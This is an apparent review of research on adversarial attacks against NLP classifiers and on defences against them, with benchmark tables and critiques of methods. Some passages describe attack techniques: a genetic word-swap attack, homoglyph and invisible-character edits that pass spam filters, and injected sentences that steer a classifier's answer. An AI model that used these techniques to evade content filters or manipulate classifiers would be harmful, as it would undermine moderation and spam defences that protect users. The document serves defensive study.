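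| FreeLB | Radius | 94.7 / 93.0 | 31.6 / 29.4 | 32.9 / 22.9 | 43.9 / 21.7 |
| TA-VAT | Radius | 94.8 / 93.0 | 31.0 / 28.2 | 34.2 / 22.8 | 45.0 / 19.2 |
| InfoBERT | Radius | 95.1 / 92.0 | 31.8 / 19.2 | 36.3 / 12.7 | 42.4 / 11.3 |
| DNE | Synonym set | 93.9 / 90.4 | 28.7 / 28.0 | 28.2 / 26.5 | 42.4 / 27.0 |
| ASCC | Synonym set | 92.3 / 87.8 | 28.2 / 19.4 | 37.0 / 14.1 | 32.7 / 11.0 |
| SAFER | Synonym set | 94.3 / 91.5 | 31.8 / 39.5 | 41.2 / 40.0 | 39.3 / 38.5 |
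| RanMASK | Number of changed words | 91.7 / 92.3 | 37.9 / 22.0 | 45.0 / 18.0 | 49.5 / 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | Number and length of steps | 95.1 / 93.2 | 51.5 / 45.3 | 55.9 / 42.9 | 41.8 / 39.9 |

FreeLB++ comes first in five of the six attack columns and also improves clean accuracy. Under TextFooler, it leads ADA by 13 points on AG News and 26 on IMDB, well beyond the sampling error of about three points either way for a single figure. But Li and colleagues designed FreeLB++, and on AG News they gave it 30 steps, the number that worked best against these same three attacks. They had in effect fitted its radius to the attacks. Even with that advantage, FreeLB++ was fooled by TextFooler on 46% of attempts on AG News.

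The secrecy rule hurt the methods that rely on synonyms. When Li and colleagues gave them the attacker's synonym set, accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER, from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE and from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC. SAFER's certificates covered swaps from a known list, and TextFooler used a different one. This helps explain why SAFER certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews in its own paper but scored 39.5% under TextFooler in the benchmark.

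ADA and AMDA had an advantage over the synonym-based methods, since they need a specific attack to generate their training examples. On AG News, ADA outperformed every other method except FreeLB++ under TextFooler. On IMDB, where the reviews are much longer, PGD and FreeLB did better than ADA under all three attacks without training on any rewritten texts.

The results for SAFER and RanMASK also depend on how they combine the answers for the random copies. The table uses averaged scores. When SAFER counted votes instead, its accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 31.8% to 78.6%. Li and colleagues attribute this to a harder search for the attacker rather than a more robust model, because a single swap rarely changes the vote count and a greedy attacker can't tell which swaps are working. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023)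 reached a similar conclusion about random masking, which worked best with one masked copy per text and became easier to attack as the number of copies grew. This suggests that much of the protection came from noisy scores that misled the attacker.

### Why AMDA did better in its own tests

In the benchmark, AMDA beat ADA only against BERT-Attack on IMDB, by 0.2 points. In Si and colleagues' own experiments, it beat ADA in every test on SST-2 and IMDB.

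The choice of model probably explains part of the difference, since the benchmark used only BERT and AMDA's largest gains were for RoBERTa. The version of AMDA matters too. For BERT on IMDB under TextFooler, mixing every token's vector had barely improved on ADA, while mixing only the opening marker's vector had done much better. The benchmark has a single row for AMDA, and its tie with ADA on that test is close to the original result for mixing every token's vector.

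Si and colleagues also tested differently, attacking each model with the recipe that had produced its training examples. The benchmark reports one clean accuracy for AMDA on each dataset, so the same model apparently faced all three attacks, though it may have trained on examples from only one. The benchmark also set tighter limits on attackers, which is why undefended BERT scored 10.3% on IMDB there and 1.64% in the earlier tests. Mixup may help most against attackers who can replace a large share of the words, but nobody has tested this by changing only the limit on replacements. So far, AMDA's advantage over ADA looks real for RoBERTa but unreliable for BERT.

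### Growth bounds and principal component removal

Newer defences try to avoid naming a region during training. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, calculate a growth bound matrix M. Each entry M_ij is a limit on how steeply output i can change with input j, anywhere in the input space. If a swap moves the inputs by δ, output i changes by at most

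Σ M_ij |δ_j|

For z₁ = 2a − 3b + 1 in the IBP example, the limits are 2 for a and 3 for b. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" moves a by 0.4 and b by 0.3, so z₁ can change by at most 2 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.7. It falls by exactly that much, from 2.4 to 0.7. Training adds the sum of all entries of M to the loss. Computing this penalty doesn't require a synonym set, but certifying a model would still require knowing how far a swap can move the inputs.

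On IMDB, a CNN trained this way had 90.2% clean accuracy and 76.3% accuracy under the PWWS attack, compared with 81.7% and 75.9% for IBP. For a bidirectional LSTM, an epoch took 25 seconds instead of nearly five minutes. The paper also describes 84.3% as certified accuracy on IMDB, but it reports the same number as accuracy under the PSO attack, and accuracy under one attack doesn't guarantee robustness to others.

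Its most striking result is for BERT, which scored 90.6% under TextFooler on IMDB, against 45.3% for FreeLB++. The FreeLB++ figure is identical to the one in the 2021 benchmark, where the attacker had different limits, so the 90.6% and 45.3% scores are not directly comparable. Bouri and Saoud also derive their bounds only for LSTMs, CNNs and a newer design called S4. When BERT supplies the embeddings, the bounds apparently cover only the layers on top of it. The result needs an independent test with a fresh attack under the benchmark's rules.

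Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a second penalty, on how quickly the slopes themselves change. Their bound on the output is the sum above plus a term for this curvature:

Σ M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|

The extra term cannot make the guarantee tighter. M already limits the slope everywhere, so the first sum is a valid bound by itself, and adding a positive number only loosens it. Any benefit must come from the smoother model that the penalty produces. Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% certified accuracy on Yahoo, a set of questions sorted by topic, and an improvement of 23.4 points over growth bound matrices. But certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy on unaltered questions, and no model in the 2025 paper exceeded 75% on unaltered Yahoo questions. The improvement implies an older figure of 67.3%, which matches the 2025 paper's result for a CNN under PSO, so the comparison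 may again be between accuracies under attack.

Principal component removal makes no assumption about the attacker at all. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, take the token vectors from the model's last layer, find the single direction that accounts for most of their total size, and subtract it:

X ← X − (Xv)vᵀ

Here X has one row per token and v is the direction, with length 1. If a text has two tokens with vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), then v is (1, 0), and the vectors become (0, 1) and (0, −1). The step removes what the tokens had in common and keeps their differences. Fine-tuning is otherwise ordinary. The idea is that attackers exploit a few dominant directions, so the model should spread its information more evenly.

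The table shows how the method, called PURE, compares with other defences of BERT on SST-2.

| Defence | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.09% | 6.32% | 30.37% | 13.78% |
| PGD | 91.21% | 12.63% | 36.57% | 22.30% |
| FreeLB | 92.15% | 10.76% | 36.63% | 20.92% |
| DNE | 86.72% | 10.94% | 24.11% | 19.67% |
| SAFER | 91.76% | 7.58% | 32.62% | 14.06% |
| PURE | 90.88% | 30.37% | 47.17% | 36.02% |

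PURE also did better than ADA, whose gains levelled off at about three or four adversarial examples per training text. However, Wang and colleagues did not test FreeLB++, the strongest method in the 2021 benchmark. PURE reduced clean accuracy on some datasets, for example from 92.3% to 88.8% on customer reviews.

The gains were much smaller for Qwen2.5, a more recent generative model. Removing one direction raised its accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler from 5.66% to 9.06% and made no difference under PWWS. Removing three raised accuracy under TextFooler to 13.18%, and removing five raised it only to 13.73% while clean accuracy fell from 93.47% to 87.64%. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger generative models spread the effect of a swap over more directions, so removing any single one helps little.

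Researchers are also extending randomised smoothing to newer systems. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to models that rank search results, and *CluCERT* (2025) uses random synonym swaps to certify the answers of large language models. In its experiments, *CluCERT* generated 1,000 altered copies of every input, which would take a lot of computation for a large model in everyday use.

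## The argument that defenders must guess attacks in advance

Almost every defence covered so far requires the defender to fix something before any attacker appears, such as an attack recipe, a synonym set or a radius. Many researchers see this as a basic weakness of training against attacks. Their argument has four premises:

1. Training shows the model only examples from recipes that the defender can run.
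2. The protection this gives stays near those examples.
3. The attacker chooses a recipe after the defender has fixed the model.
4. Nobody can list every possible recipe.

If all four are true, the defender must guess the right attacks or stay exposed.

In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) study software that detects hate speech, rumours and extremist posts. They write that adversarial training requires prior knowledge of attacks and protects mostly against those seen in training, and that the set of attacks is "vast, potentially infinite". Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue the same for images. They cite a benchmark in which the best defence scored only 3.3% against the worst-case attack, and conclude that defenders cannot anticipate every type of attack that will exist.

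### Training without a recipe

The first premise is true by definition of ADA and adversarial training, but not of training on regions of embedding space, where the defender has to guess a synonym set or a radius instead.

A few methods assume neither, such as removing the dominant direction from BERT's token vectors. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested an image method called AugMix, which trains on blends of randomly altered copies of each image. They scored models on six attacks kept out of training, with 100 meaning that a model does as well as one trained on the attack itself. AugMix raised a standard network's score from 13.2 to 23.2, still far below 100.

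Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, asked how much a learner must find out about an attack before anyone can prove that its classifier is robust. They write U(x) for the set of altered versions of x that the attacker may use. The aim is a low value of

R = E [ max over z in U(x) of 1(f(z) ≠ y) ]

which is the share of inputs for which at least one permitted version fools the classifier f. The learner does not know U and has to get information about it in some other way. The guarantee depends on the kind of information.

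| What the learner can use | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|
| A perfect attacker, which finds an error in U(x) whenever one exists | Every alteration in U |
| One imperfect attack recipe | Future attacks by that recipe, if it does not change |
| Real attacks as they happen, with the correct answer after each | The total number of attacks that succeed |

With a perfect attacker, the learner goes through the training set repeatedly, learns from each error the attacker finds, and stops after a full pass without errors. This resembles adversarial training, but somebody has to build the perfect attacker, and Montasser and colleagues note that its builder must specify U, the set of possible attacks, inside it. The builder therefore still has to guess the attacks in advance. For text, a perfect attacker might also have to rule out billions of rewrites of a single sentence.

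TextFooler and the other recipes are imperfect attacks, so a defender who uses one could hope to prove robustness only to that same recipe. As of 2021, nobody had proved even this weaker guarantee for ordinary adversarial training. The proofs use considerably more complicated learning methods.

Montasser and colleagues also proved that even a learner that knows exactly how unaltered inputs are distributed may need a minimum number of answers from the perfect attacker, and that this minimum grows with the complexity of the set of classifiers the learner chooses from. This supports a modified first premise, that a guarantee requires some information about what the attacker may do, although the defender does not have to run a recipe.

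### How far protection can reach

Models generalize from their training examples, so training against one attack can also protect against others. In tests by Kang and colleagues, an ordinary image classifier scored 14.0 on held-out attacks. Training against a single attack, which limited the total change to an image, raised the score to 50.7. The held-out attacks included simulated snow and warped images, which look nothing like the training attack. Adding a second training attack doubled the computation and raised the score only to 50.9.

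Training harder against one attack can weaken protection against others. The most common training attack for images can change each pixel only up to a set limit. When Kang and colleagues raised that limit eightfold, the model's score against the same attack rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but its score against attacks held out of training fell from 42.3 to 31.8. A defender who tested only against the training attack would have missed this decline.

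Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, worked out a condition under which protection carries over. Let S be the set of alterations used in training and T a larger set available to the attacker. The model first turns an input into features h(x), and a final layer classifies those features. The variation of the features over T is

V(h, T) = E [ max over x₁, x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ]

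or how far apart the attacker can push the features of two versions of the same input. The extra loss from facing T instead of S is then limited:

L_T − L_S ≤ ρσV(h, T)

Here σ limits how fast the final layer's output can change as the features change, and ρ does the same for the loss.

The defender cannot calculate V(h, T) without knowing T. The bound becomes useful if variation over S limits variation over T, so that making the features vary less under known attacks also makes them vary less under unknown ones. Dai and colleagues proved that this link exists for simple linear features and several standard ways of limiting changes to images. They also showed that it fails when S contains only the original input, because variation over S is then always zero, however large the variation over T.

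By the same reasoning, training on synonyms need not protect against typos. A flexible network could give "heart" and all its synonyms identical features, so that variation over synonym swaps is zero, and still give the typo "herat" very different features. Training on synonyms doesn't rule this out, though a real network may do better.

The 2022 paper also added a penalty on V(h, S) to adversarial training. For one image classifier, the penalty helped against attacks not used in training, but accuracy against an attacker who could choose among several types of attack rose only from 2.48% to 12.59%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 82.83% to 72.91%.

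For text, one result from Chai and colleagues fits poorly with their own statement of the argument. They trained a group of five detectors on rumours altered by three attacks, then tested it with a fourth, ExplainDrive, that the training had not used. Adversarial training lowered the attacks' success rate from 13.64% to 10.59% for the known attacks and from 16.80% to 13.16% for the new one. Both reductions are a little over a fifth, so the training protected almost as well against the new attack as against the known ones.

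Two features of the test weaken this result. The training attacks edited characters, words and whole sentences, and ExplainDrive edits text at more than one of these levels, so it introduced few new kinds of edit. Chai and colleagues also seem to have tested every defence on one fixed set of altered texts instead of running new attacks. Still, the second premise is too strong if "near" means "from the same recipe".

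### What limits an attacker who moves last

Researchers often describe robustness as a game between a defender and an attacker. In Dai and colleagues' 2024 position paper, the defender first chooses a training method for a stated set of alterations. The attacker, who knows the method, then chooses how to search that set. The defender wins if the error rate stays below one threshold on attacked inputs and below another on unaltered ones. Real attackers can also use alterations outside the stated set. For example, Kang and colleagues describe online advertisers who changed pixels in their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on earlier adverts.

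But attackers are limited in what they can do. Someone who posts a threat wants people to understand it. Chai and colleagues point out that changing "I want to kill you" to "I want to play basketball" would get past a detector but defeat the purpose. Attackers also need to test their texts, and a website could detect a long run of near-identical posts from one account. Finally, the altered text has to arrive intact, so a site that strips out invisible characters blocks every attack that depends on them.

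None of these limits restricts attackers much. Another example from Chai and colleagues, "I would love to send you to heaven today", keeps the threat but changes far more words than most recipes allow. A real attacker has no reason to stay within a recipe's similarity threshold. Attackers can also avoid the query limit by reusing texts made for another model.

Examples made to fool one network may fool others less often than Chai and colleagues suggest. They cite Jin and colleagues as showing that such examples fooled two other networks 84.9% and 90.2% of the time. But those numbers appear to be the percentages of examples that the other networks classified correctly, as were the similar figures for examples made against BERT. If so, the attacks rarely transferred, and limiting queries protects a model more than the citation implies.

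Chai and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything about the detector. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle, an old security rule that a system should stay safe even if all its details are public. This assumption is sensible for testing because attackers can often find out which model a site uses, but tests based on it may overstate the danger from an ordinary user who makes only a few guesses.

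### New recipes and old families

New recipes appear every year. Singh and colleagues introduced GAversary, a genetic algorithm that improves a population of rewrites over many rounds. It stores each rewrite as a list of changes to the original. For "green grapes are very tasty", one list might replace "grapes" with "apples" and "very" with "highly". The search works as follows:

1. Create a population of rewrites, each with up to five changed words.
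2. Pick pairs of rewrites, favouring those closest to fooling the classifier, and combine their changes at random.
3. In each new rewrite, blank out a random word and use up to four words on either side to find replacements that fit the context. Keep the one that moves the classifier furthest towards a wrong answer.
4. Repeat until a rewrite succeeds or the search reaches its limit on rounds.

The table gives the accuracy of undefended classifiers under this attack and two older ones.

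| Classifier and texts | No attack | A2T | BAE | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, film reviews | 76.8% | 44.3% | 27.6% | 5.8% |
| BERT, film reviews | 84.2% | 59.8% | 36.5% | 19.5% |
| CNN, news | 91.6% | 82.2% | 73.9% | 56.9% |
| BERT, news | 95.1% | 82.9% | 81.6% | 73.2% |

GAversary did best partly because its rules were looser. It has no part-of-speech or sentence-similarity constraint, and on film reviews it changed about 21% of the words, compared with 12% to 14% for the other two. Some of its changes are plainly bad, such as "over per screen" for "over the screen".

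GAversary also isn't clearly stronger than attacks that defenders already knew. Its results for BERT on film reviews amount to a success rate of about 77%. TextFooler, from 2019, succeeded 91.6% of the time against BERT on the same dataset in Yoo and Qi's tests. Singh and colleagues did not compare GAversary with TextFooler. They also did not attack any model trained on adversarial examples, so their work shows how easily someone can build a new recipe, but not that new recipes defeat such models.

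There is no limit to the number of possible attack recipes, but many are variations on a few kinds of edit. A recipe has four components, and a new recipe may change only some of them. GAversary, for example, has a new search method and a new way of proposing words, but it still swaps single words and uses the same counter-fitted embeddings as TextFooler. If defenders could protect a model against every word swap, they would not need to know that GAversary existed.

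Occasionally a new attack also uses a new kind of edit. TREPAT, a 2025 attack recipe that Chai and colleagues used in their tests, has a large language model rephrase parts of a text, breaks the rephrasings into smaller edits, and searches for a combination that fools the classifier. A defender who had trained only on synonym swaps and typos would have seen no examples of many of these edits, and nobody can prove that a list of attack families is complete.

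### Guessing the recipe, the family or the limits

The argument's conclusion is much more worrying if defenders must predict the exact attack method than if they need only describe what an attacker can do.

| What the defender guesses | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The recipe | Training on TextFooler's examples | A better search or looser constraints find other swaps |
| The family | Training on word swaps from several sources | The attacker uses typos or rephrases sentences |
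| Only the limits | Certifying a text against any changes to five words | The attacker changes six words, or inserts one |

Guessing the limits has an advantage that Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal's definitions make exact. They call an attacker "foreseen" if everything the attacker can do lies inside the set that the defender assumed, so that T is a subset of S. The worst case over a smaller set cannot be worse than the worst case over a larger one, so

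L_T ≤ L_S

whichever recipe the attacker uses. A defender who has really limited the worst-case loss over S is therefore safe from every foreseen attacker, including those with recipes that nobody has invented yet. Certified methods achieve this for the texts they can certify, but ordinary adversarial training does not.

So a defender can assume a wider range of attacks than attackers actually use and still be safe. This usually lowers accuracy on unaltered texts, as with IBP, and very broad limits also include rewrites that change the correct answer.

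The argument is therefore right that a defender has to assume something about attacks, but wrong if it means that the defender has to predict specific attack recipes. Facts about the setting, such as how long posts can be and which characters a site accepts, can help a defender choose which limits to assume. These facts do not show how freely an attacker will reword a sentence, which remains the hardest thing to guess.

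### Retraining after an attack

Defenders could also accept that some attacks will succeed and focus on recovering quickly. In their position paper, Dai, Xiang and colleagues call this "adversarial resilience" and define it by four requirements. The model must keep its error low on attacks it has already seen, have a somewhat higher but tolerable error on a new attack, quickly bring that error back down to the low level, and stay accurate on unaltered inputs throughout.

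Montasser and colleagues proved that learning from real attacks can limit how many succeed in total. Suppose a filter blocks messages whose score is above some cut-off, and the right cut-off is one of 1,024 values. The learner classifies each message as the majority of the remaining cut-offs would. Each successful attack rules out at least half of them once the learner sees the correct answer. After ten successful attacks, only one cut-off is left, and the filter makes no more mistakes. The learner never needs to know how the attacker creates the attacks. But some attacker can force at least five mistakes, even if the learner knows exactly what ordinary messages look like.

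The general limit is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes a learner can be forced to make before it settles on the right classifier. It is ten in this example but far too large to be useful for BERT. BERT has 110 million parameters stored as 32-bit numbers, so the halving argument allows up to 3.52 billion successful attacks. The proof assumes that at least one setting of the parameters resists every permitted attack.

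Retraining depends on someone finding the harmful posts that get past a detector and labeling them correctly. Even then, the defender may have only a handful of altered texts and no access to the method that produced them. Dai, Xiang and colleagues therefore propose first studying an easier problem, in which the defender learns what kind of alteration the new attack uses. Retraining is better suited to a spam filter, where one missed message does little harm, than to a system where a single failure is serious.

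### Cleaning or rejecting the input

A defender can also try to undo the attacker's changes before the text reaches the classifier. For example, spelling correction turns "herat" back into "heart" without any adversarial training. But it doesn't reverse a swap to a common synonym, which is spelled correctly, and attackers who know the defender uses it can avoid typos.

Large language models can clean up more kinds of edit. Chai and colleagues compared several defences of a BERT rumour detector. The table gives the success rate of each attack, so a lower rate means a better defence. TFAdjusted is a stricter version of TextFooler.

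| Defence | DeepWordBug | TFAdjusted | TREPAT | ExplainDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 58.3% | 43.6% | 75.0% |
| Adversarial training | 50.6% | 48.7% | 39.7% | 63.4% |
| Adversarial training in embedding space | 56.3% | 57.1% | 43.6% | 72.1% |
| Detecting and restoring altered texts | 31.8% | 30.2% | 33.5% | 41.2% |
| Cleaning by a language model | 19.4% | 21.0% | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| Averaging over a language model's rewrites | 16.0% | 16.4% | 23.3% | 31.9% |

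The last row is their own method. A language model rewrites each post several times, the detector scores the original and all the rewrites, and the average decides. The idea is that an attacker has tuned one particular wording, while the rewrites keep the meaning and lose the tuning. With N rewrites, they prove that the chance of a correct answer is at least

1 − σ² / ((N + 1)δ²)

where σ² is the variance of the scores and δ is the distance between their expected value and the decision threshold. If σ² is 0.04, δ is 0.2 and N is 9, the chance is at least 90%.

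This proof assumes that the scores vary independently and that the attacker's own wording has the same expected score as the rewrites. The scores may not be independent, because rewrites of one post by one language model are likely to share mistakes. If the correlation between any two scores were 0.5, the guaranteed chance in the same example would fall from 90% to 45%. Some of the protection may also come from noisy scores, as with SAFER.

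Even this method involves a guess, because the instructions to the language model mention misspellings, synonym swaps and rephrased sentences as possible attacks. But the guess is broad, and the defender can change it by editing a sentence instead of retraining the detector.

Finally, a classifier can refuse to answer when an input looks suspicious. Montasser and colleagues describe a method by Goldwasser and others (2020) that rarely rejects ordinary inputs and makes few errors on the inputs it accepts, even if an unknown attacker chose the test inputs. The method needs a batch of the test inputs first, and it may reject most of the altered inputs. A website could send rejected posts to human moderators, but an attacker could then overwhelm the moderators by submitting altered posts in bulk.

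## Whether training against one attack protects against another

Even among synonym attacks, Yoo and Qi found mixed results on whether training against one protects against another. To test protection against other kinds of edit, researchers leave whole attack families out of training and then attack the model with them.

### How to run the test

A careful version of the test has four steps:

1. Choose the attack families to train on and set the others aside.
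2. Train a model on the ordinary data plus altered texts from the chosen families.
3. Train a control on the ordinary data plus the same number of extra texts, left unaltered.
4. Attack both models with the held-out families.

The control shows how much of any change comes from the extra training alone. It also helps to train another model on the held-out attack, to see how much there was to gain. The share of the possible gain that carries over is then

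(a_out − a_none) / (a_in − a_none)

Here a_none is the accuracy under attack without adversarial training, a_in is the accuracy when training includes that attack, and a_out is the accuracy when training leaves it out.

*From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) describes an early test of this kind, run on RoBERTa without a control. The attacks include scrambling letters, dropping vowels, inserting symbols and substituting look-alike characters. The table shows the average gain under attack, in percentage points of the model's score on unaltered text.

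| Training | Tagging parts of speech | Judging whether one sentence follows from another | Detecting toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the attack used in the test | 16 | 20 | 12 |
| On all the other attacks | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| On one other attack | 1 | 3 | 7 |

Training on all the other attacks gave a quarter of the possible gain on the first task, half on the second and three quarters on the third. The last figure is probably too high. Adversarial training also improved the toxicity detector's score on unaltered comments, so some of its gain under attack may have come from more training, and there was no control to test this.

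### Spam text messages

In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained a spam filter, a small four-layer version of BERT, against two attacks and tested it on seven others. One training attack inserts a random letter into a word, and the other inserts invisible characters. The researchers altered 10% of the training spam with these attacks and added the altered messages to the training set. For the test, they applied the seven other attacks to copies of 300 other spam messages. The table gives the percentage of altered spam that each model caught.

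| Held-out attack | No adversarial training | Trained on two attacks | Trained on all nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space inside a word | 94.1 | 96.4 | 98.7 |
| Deleted letter | 95.2 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| Similar-looking digit or symbol | 96.4 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| Related word | 97.2 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| Two letters swapped | 95.9 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 41.3 | 79.7 | 99.5 |
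| Characters that reverse the display order | 86.5 | 94.2 | 98.2 |

Salman and colleagues put the first five attacks in the same class as letter insertion. On these, the model trained on two attacks came within 2.3 points of the model trained on all nine, and they conclude that protection carries over almost completely within a class. But BERT without adversarial training was already within 4.6 points of the model trained on all nine, so there was little left to gain. On added spaces, training on two attacks achieved only half of the possible gain, though with 300 messages that comparison depends on about seven messages either way.

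On look-alike letters, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 79.7%, which is two thirds of the possible gain and a larger share than for added spaces. But one altered message in five still gets through, and accuracy is 19.8 points below that of the fully trained model. Spammers could use this attack in practice. When Salman and colleagues sent test messages between phones, the look-alike letters arrived intact on both an iPhone and an Android phone. Three spam-filtering apps that caught 79% to 90% of unaltered spam caught only 40% to 43% of the look-alike versions. The reordering characters did not survive sending, so the result for them has little practical importance.

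The experiment had only one random seed, a fixed set of altered messages and no control with extra unaltered messages. More seriously, Salman and colleagues altered only spam, so a model could do well on their test by learning that odd characters mean spam, without recovering the words behind them. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) found a similar problem in tests of software that detects AI-written text. Earlier studies had usually altered only the AI-written texts. When the researchers altered the human texts in the same way, the apparent gains disappeared, and detectors misclassified up to 100% of the altered human texts. Some legitimate text messages also contain foreign letters or invisible characters, and the spam study does not show how the trained filter would treat them.

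### The ensemble and its false positives

To catch more of the look-alike spam, Salman and colleagues combined detectors that split up text differently. Their preferred ensemble consists of the BERT trained on two attacks, an LSTM, and fastText, a simple classifier that works from pieces of words. It flags a message if any of the three classifies it as spam. The ensemble caught 88.6% of the look-alike spam according to the paper's table, though the paper's text also gives 91.42%.

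The idea is that a message altered to fool one detector may not fool the others. The LSTM caught 72.4% of look-alike spam by itself, and fastText caught 33.4%. If the three detectors made mistakes independently, together they would catch

1 − (1 − 0.797)(1 − 0.724)(1 − 0.334) = 96.3%

The actual figure is well below that, so the detectors miss many of the same messages.

An ensemble that flags a message when any one detector does also produces every detector's false positives. The table shows the effect if 5% of all messages are spam. Salman and colleagues calculated the figures for the adversarially trained BERT, and the other two rows are calculated from their error rates with the same formula.

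| Detector | Look-alike spam caught | Legitimate messages flagged | Share of flagged messages that are legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on all nine attacks | 99.5% | 0.82% | 14% |
| Ensemble of three | 88.6% | 2.94% | 36% |
| Ensemble of seven, none adversarially trained | 85.0% | 11.36% | 68% |

Requiring two of the three detectors to flag a message would reduce false positives, and Salman and colleagues recommend stricter voting for channels that carry bank alerts and one-time passwords. But under the two-vote rule, the ensemble catches only 48.6% of look-alike spam, far less than its BERT detector catches alone, because the other two detectors often outvote it.

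A defender who already knows about look-alike letters has better options than an ensemble, such as training on them or converting them back to ordinary letters before classification. *Baszta* (2026) takes the second approach for a Polish safety classifier. On text with digits in place of letters, a similar conversion raised the classifier's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 0.415 to 0.471, compared with 0.496 on unaltered text. The paper calls this test a "partly closed loop" because the conversion undoes alterations that the researchers made themselves. The ensemble may help against an alteration nobody has listed, but it also blocks more messages every day, even when nobody is attacking.

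### Injected sentences and odd characters

Khan and Akhil P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, ran a larger test at Intel, and this one included the control. They attacked Laya, a model that reads a text, a question and a list of named options and gives each option a probability. It is in effect a classifier whose user names the categories when running it. Laya has 421 million parameters and builds on ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT.

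Their catalogue contains 81 conditions, each a fixed edit that a program applied to 566 test items. Eighteen conditions belong to four "build" families, which a defence may train on:

- sentences that order the model to choose a particular option
- an option's name planted in the text as if it were the label
- character noise, such as typos, look-alike letters and invisible spaces
- neutral boilerplate, such as office notices, before or after the text

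Another 49 conditions form nine held-out families, and 14 are controls for studying how the attacks work. Unlike Si and colleagues' fixed sets, the test set isn't a collection of one model's mistakes, because the edits are fixed in advance.

Khan and Akhil P fine-tuned Laya on 2,818 ordinary rows plus 761 extra rows, which were plain copies for the control and the same rows with attacks from one or all of the build families for the other models. The table shows how often the held-out attacks succeeded against the control, and how many percentage points that rate changed after each kind of training. It counts only items that the models got right before the attack.

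| Held-out attack | Control | Trained on orders | Trained on character noise | Trained on boilerplate | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected sentences: new orders, fake chat markup, false claims of approval | 34.3% | −30.0 | −4.5 | −15.8 | −30.0 |
| Disguised injections, and floods of text naming an option | 16.5% | −9.6 | −2.0 | −6.5 | −8.6 |
| Edited option descriptions and decoy options | 5.2% | −3.6 | +0.1 | −1.8 | −2.1 |
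| Unicode tricks | 34.7% | −2.2 | −3.7 | −1.8 | −3.0 |
| New neutral boilerplate | 17.0% | +0.4 | +6.2 | −7.7 | −7.4 |

Each comparison uses the items that both models get right, so the control's figures shift by about a point from one comparison to the next. Between the control and the model trained on all four families, the success rate of injected sentences fell from 33.4% to 3.4%. The average rate for Unicode tricks and neutral boilerplate fell only from 25.4% to 20.2%. Boilerplate accounted for most of that improvement, and Unicode tricks alone still succeeded about a third of the time.

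Khan and Akhil P also wrote a set of cleaning rules based on the build families and froze the code before producing any held-out results. On an earlier fine-tuned Laya, the rules cut the success rate of orders and planted labels by 72%, but cut that of held-out injected sentences by only 27%. Handwritten rules can therefore be tied to known attacks even more closely than training is. A second set of rules, written with the list of held-out families in mind, cut the success rate of Unicode tricks from 34.9% to 1.5%, while the first set had cut it only to 23.7%. This suggests that Unicode tricks are easy to remove for someone who knows which ones to expect.

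The exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. Language models wrote all the test items and their labels, every model was a version of Laya, and the same two people devised the attacks and the defences. Each adversarial fine-tune used a single seed. Two seeds of an ordinary fine-tune differed by 1.1 points on average across the families. The three-point improvement on Unicode tricks is not much larger than that difference, while the 30-point improvement on injected sentences is far larger.

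### Why protection stops where it does

The injected sentences differ in wording and tone, but all name the option the attacker wants. Khan and Akhil P isolated the effect of naming an option in tests on the original Laya. An order that named no option moved the answer to the attacker's choice on 5.2% of items, barely more than an unrelated word did. A sentence stating that the answer was definitely *not* a certain option moved the answer to that option on 31.9% of items.

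Training on any attack with this feature therefore helped against the rest. Training on planted labels, which contain no order, cut the success rate of held-out injected sentences by 29.1 points, almost as much as training on orders did. Even training on boilerplate, which contains neither an order nor an option's name, roughly halved that rate. The model may have learned in part to discount text added before or after the real message.

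Character edits change how software splits text into tokens, before the model processes it. A Latin "a" and a Cyrillic "а" look the same but have different Unicode numbers. If an attacker puts the Cyrillic letter into "cash", the altered word has no entry in the vocabulary, so the software splits it into smaller or unfamiliar pieces. A typo also breaks up a word, but into pieces of the Latin alphabet that were in the model's training data. Salman and colleagues think this is why training on inserted letters protected against other typos better than against look-alike letters.

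Khan and Akhil P's results fit the explanation. Across 16 character attacks on the earlier fine-tuned model, attacks that produced more tokens generally caused a greater loss of right answers, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The model lost 72% of its right answers when an invisible space was added after every character, but only 2.6% when the attack used a character that just reverses the display order. Heavier edits both change more of the text and create more tokens, so the correlation could partly reflect the amount of editing. But even among attacks on 30% of characters, the loss varied, from 19.7% with Cyrillic look-alikes to 36.5% with invisible spaces and 41.0% with soft hyphens.

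The same attack can also affect two tokenisers very differently. Salman and colleagues tested two public spam detectors from one developer, one built on RoBERTa and the other on DistilBERT. When the spam contained invisible characters, the RoBERTa detector caught 17.6% of it and the DistilBERT detector caught 91.3%. Two attacks may therefore belong to separate families for one model but not for another.

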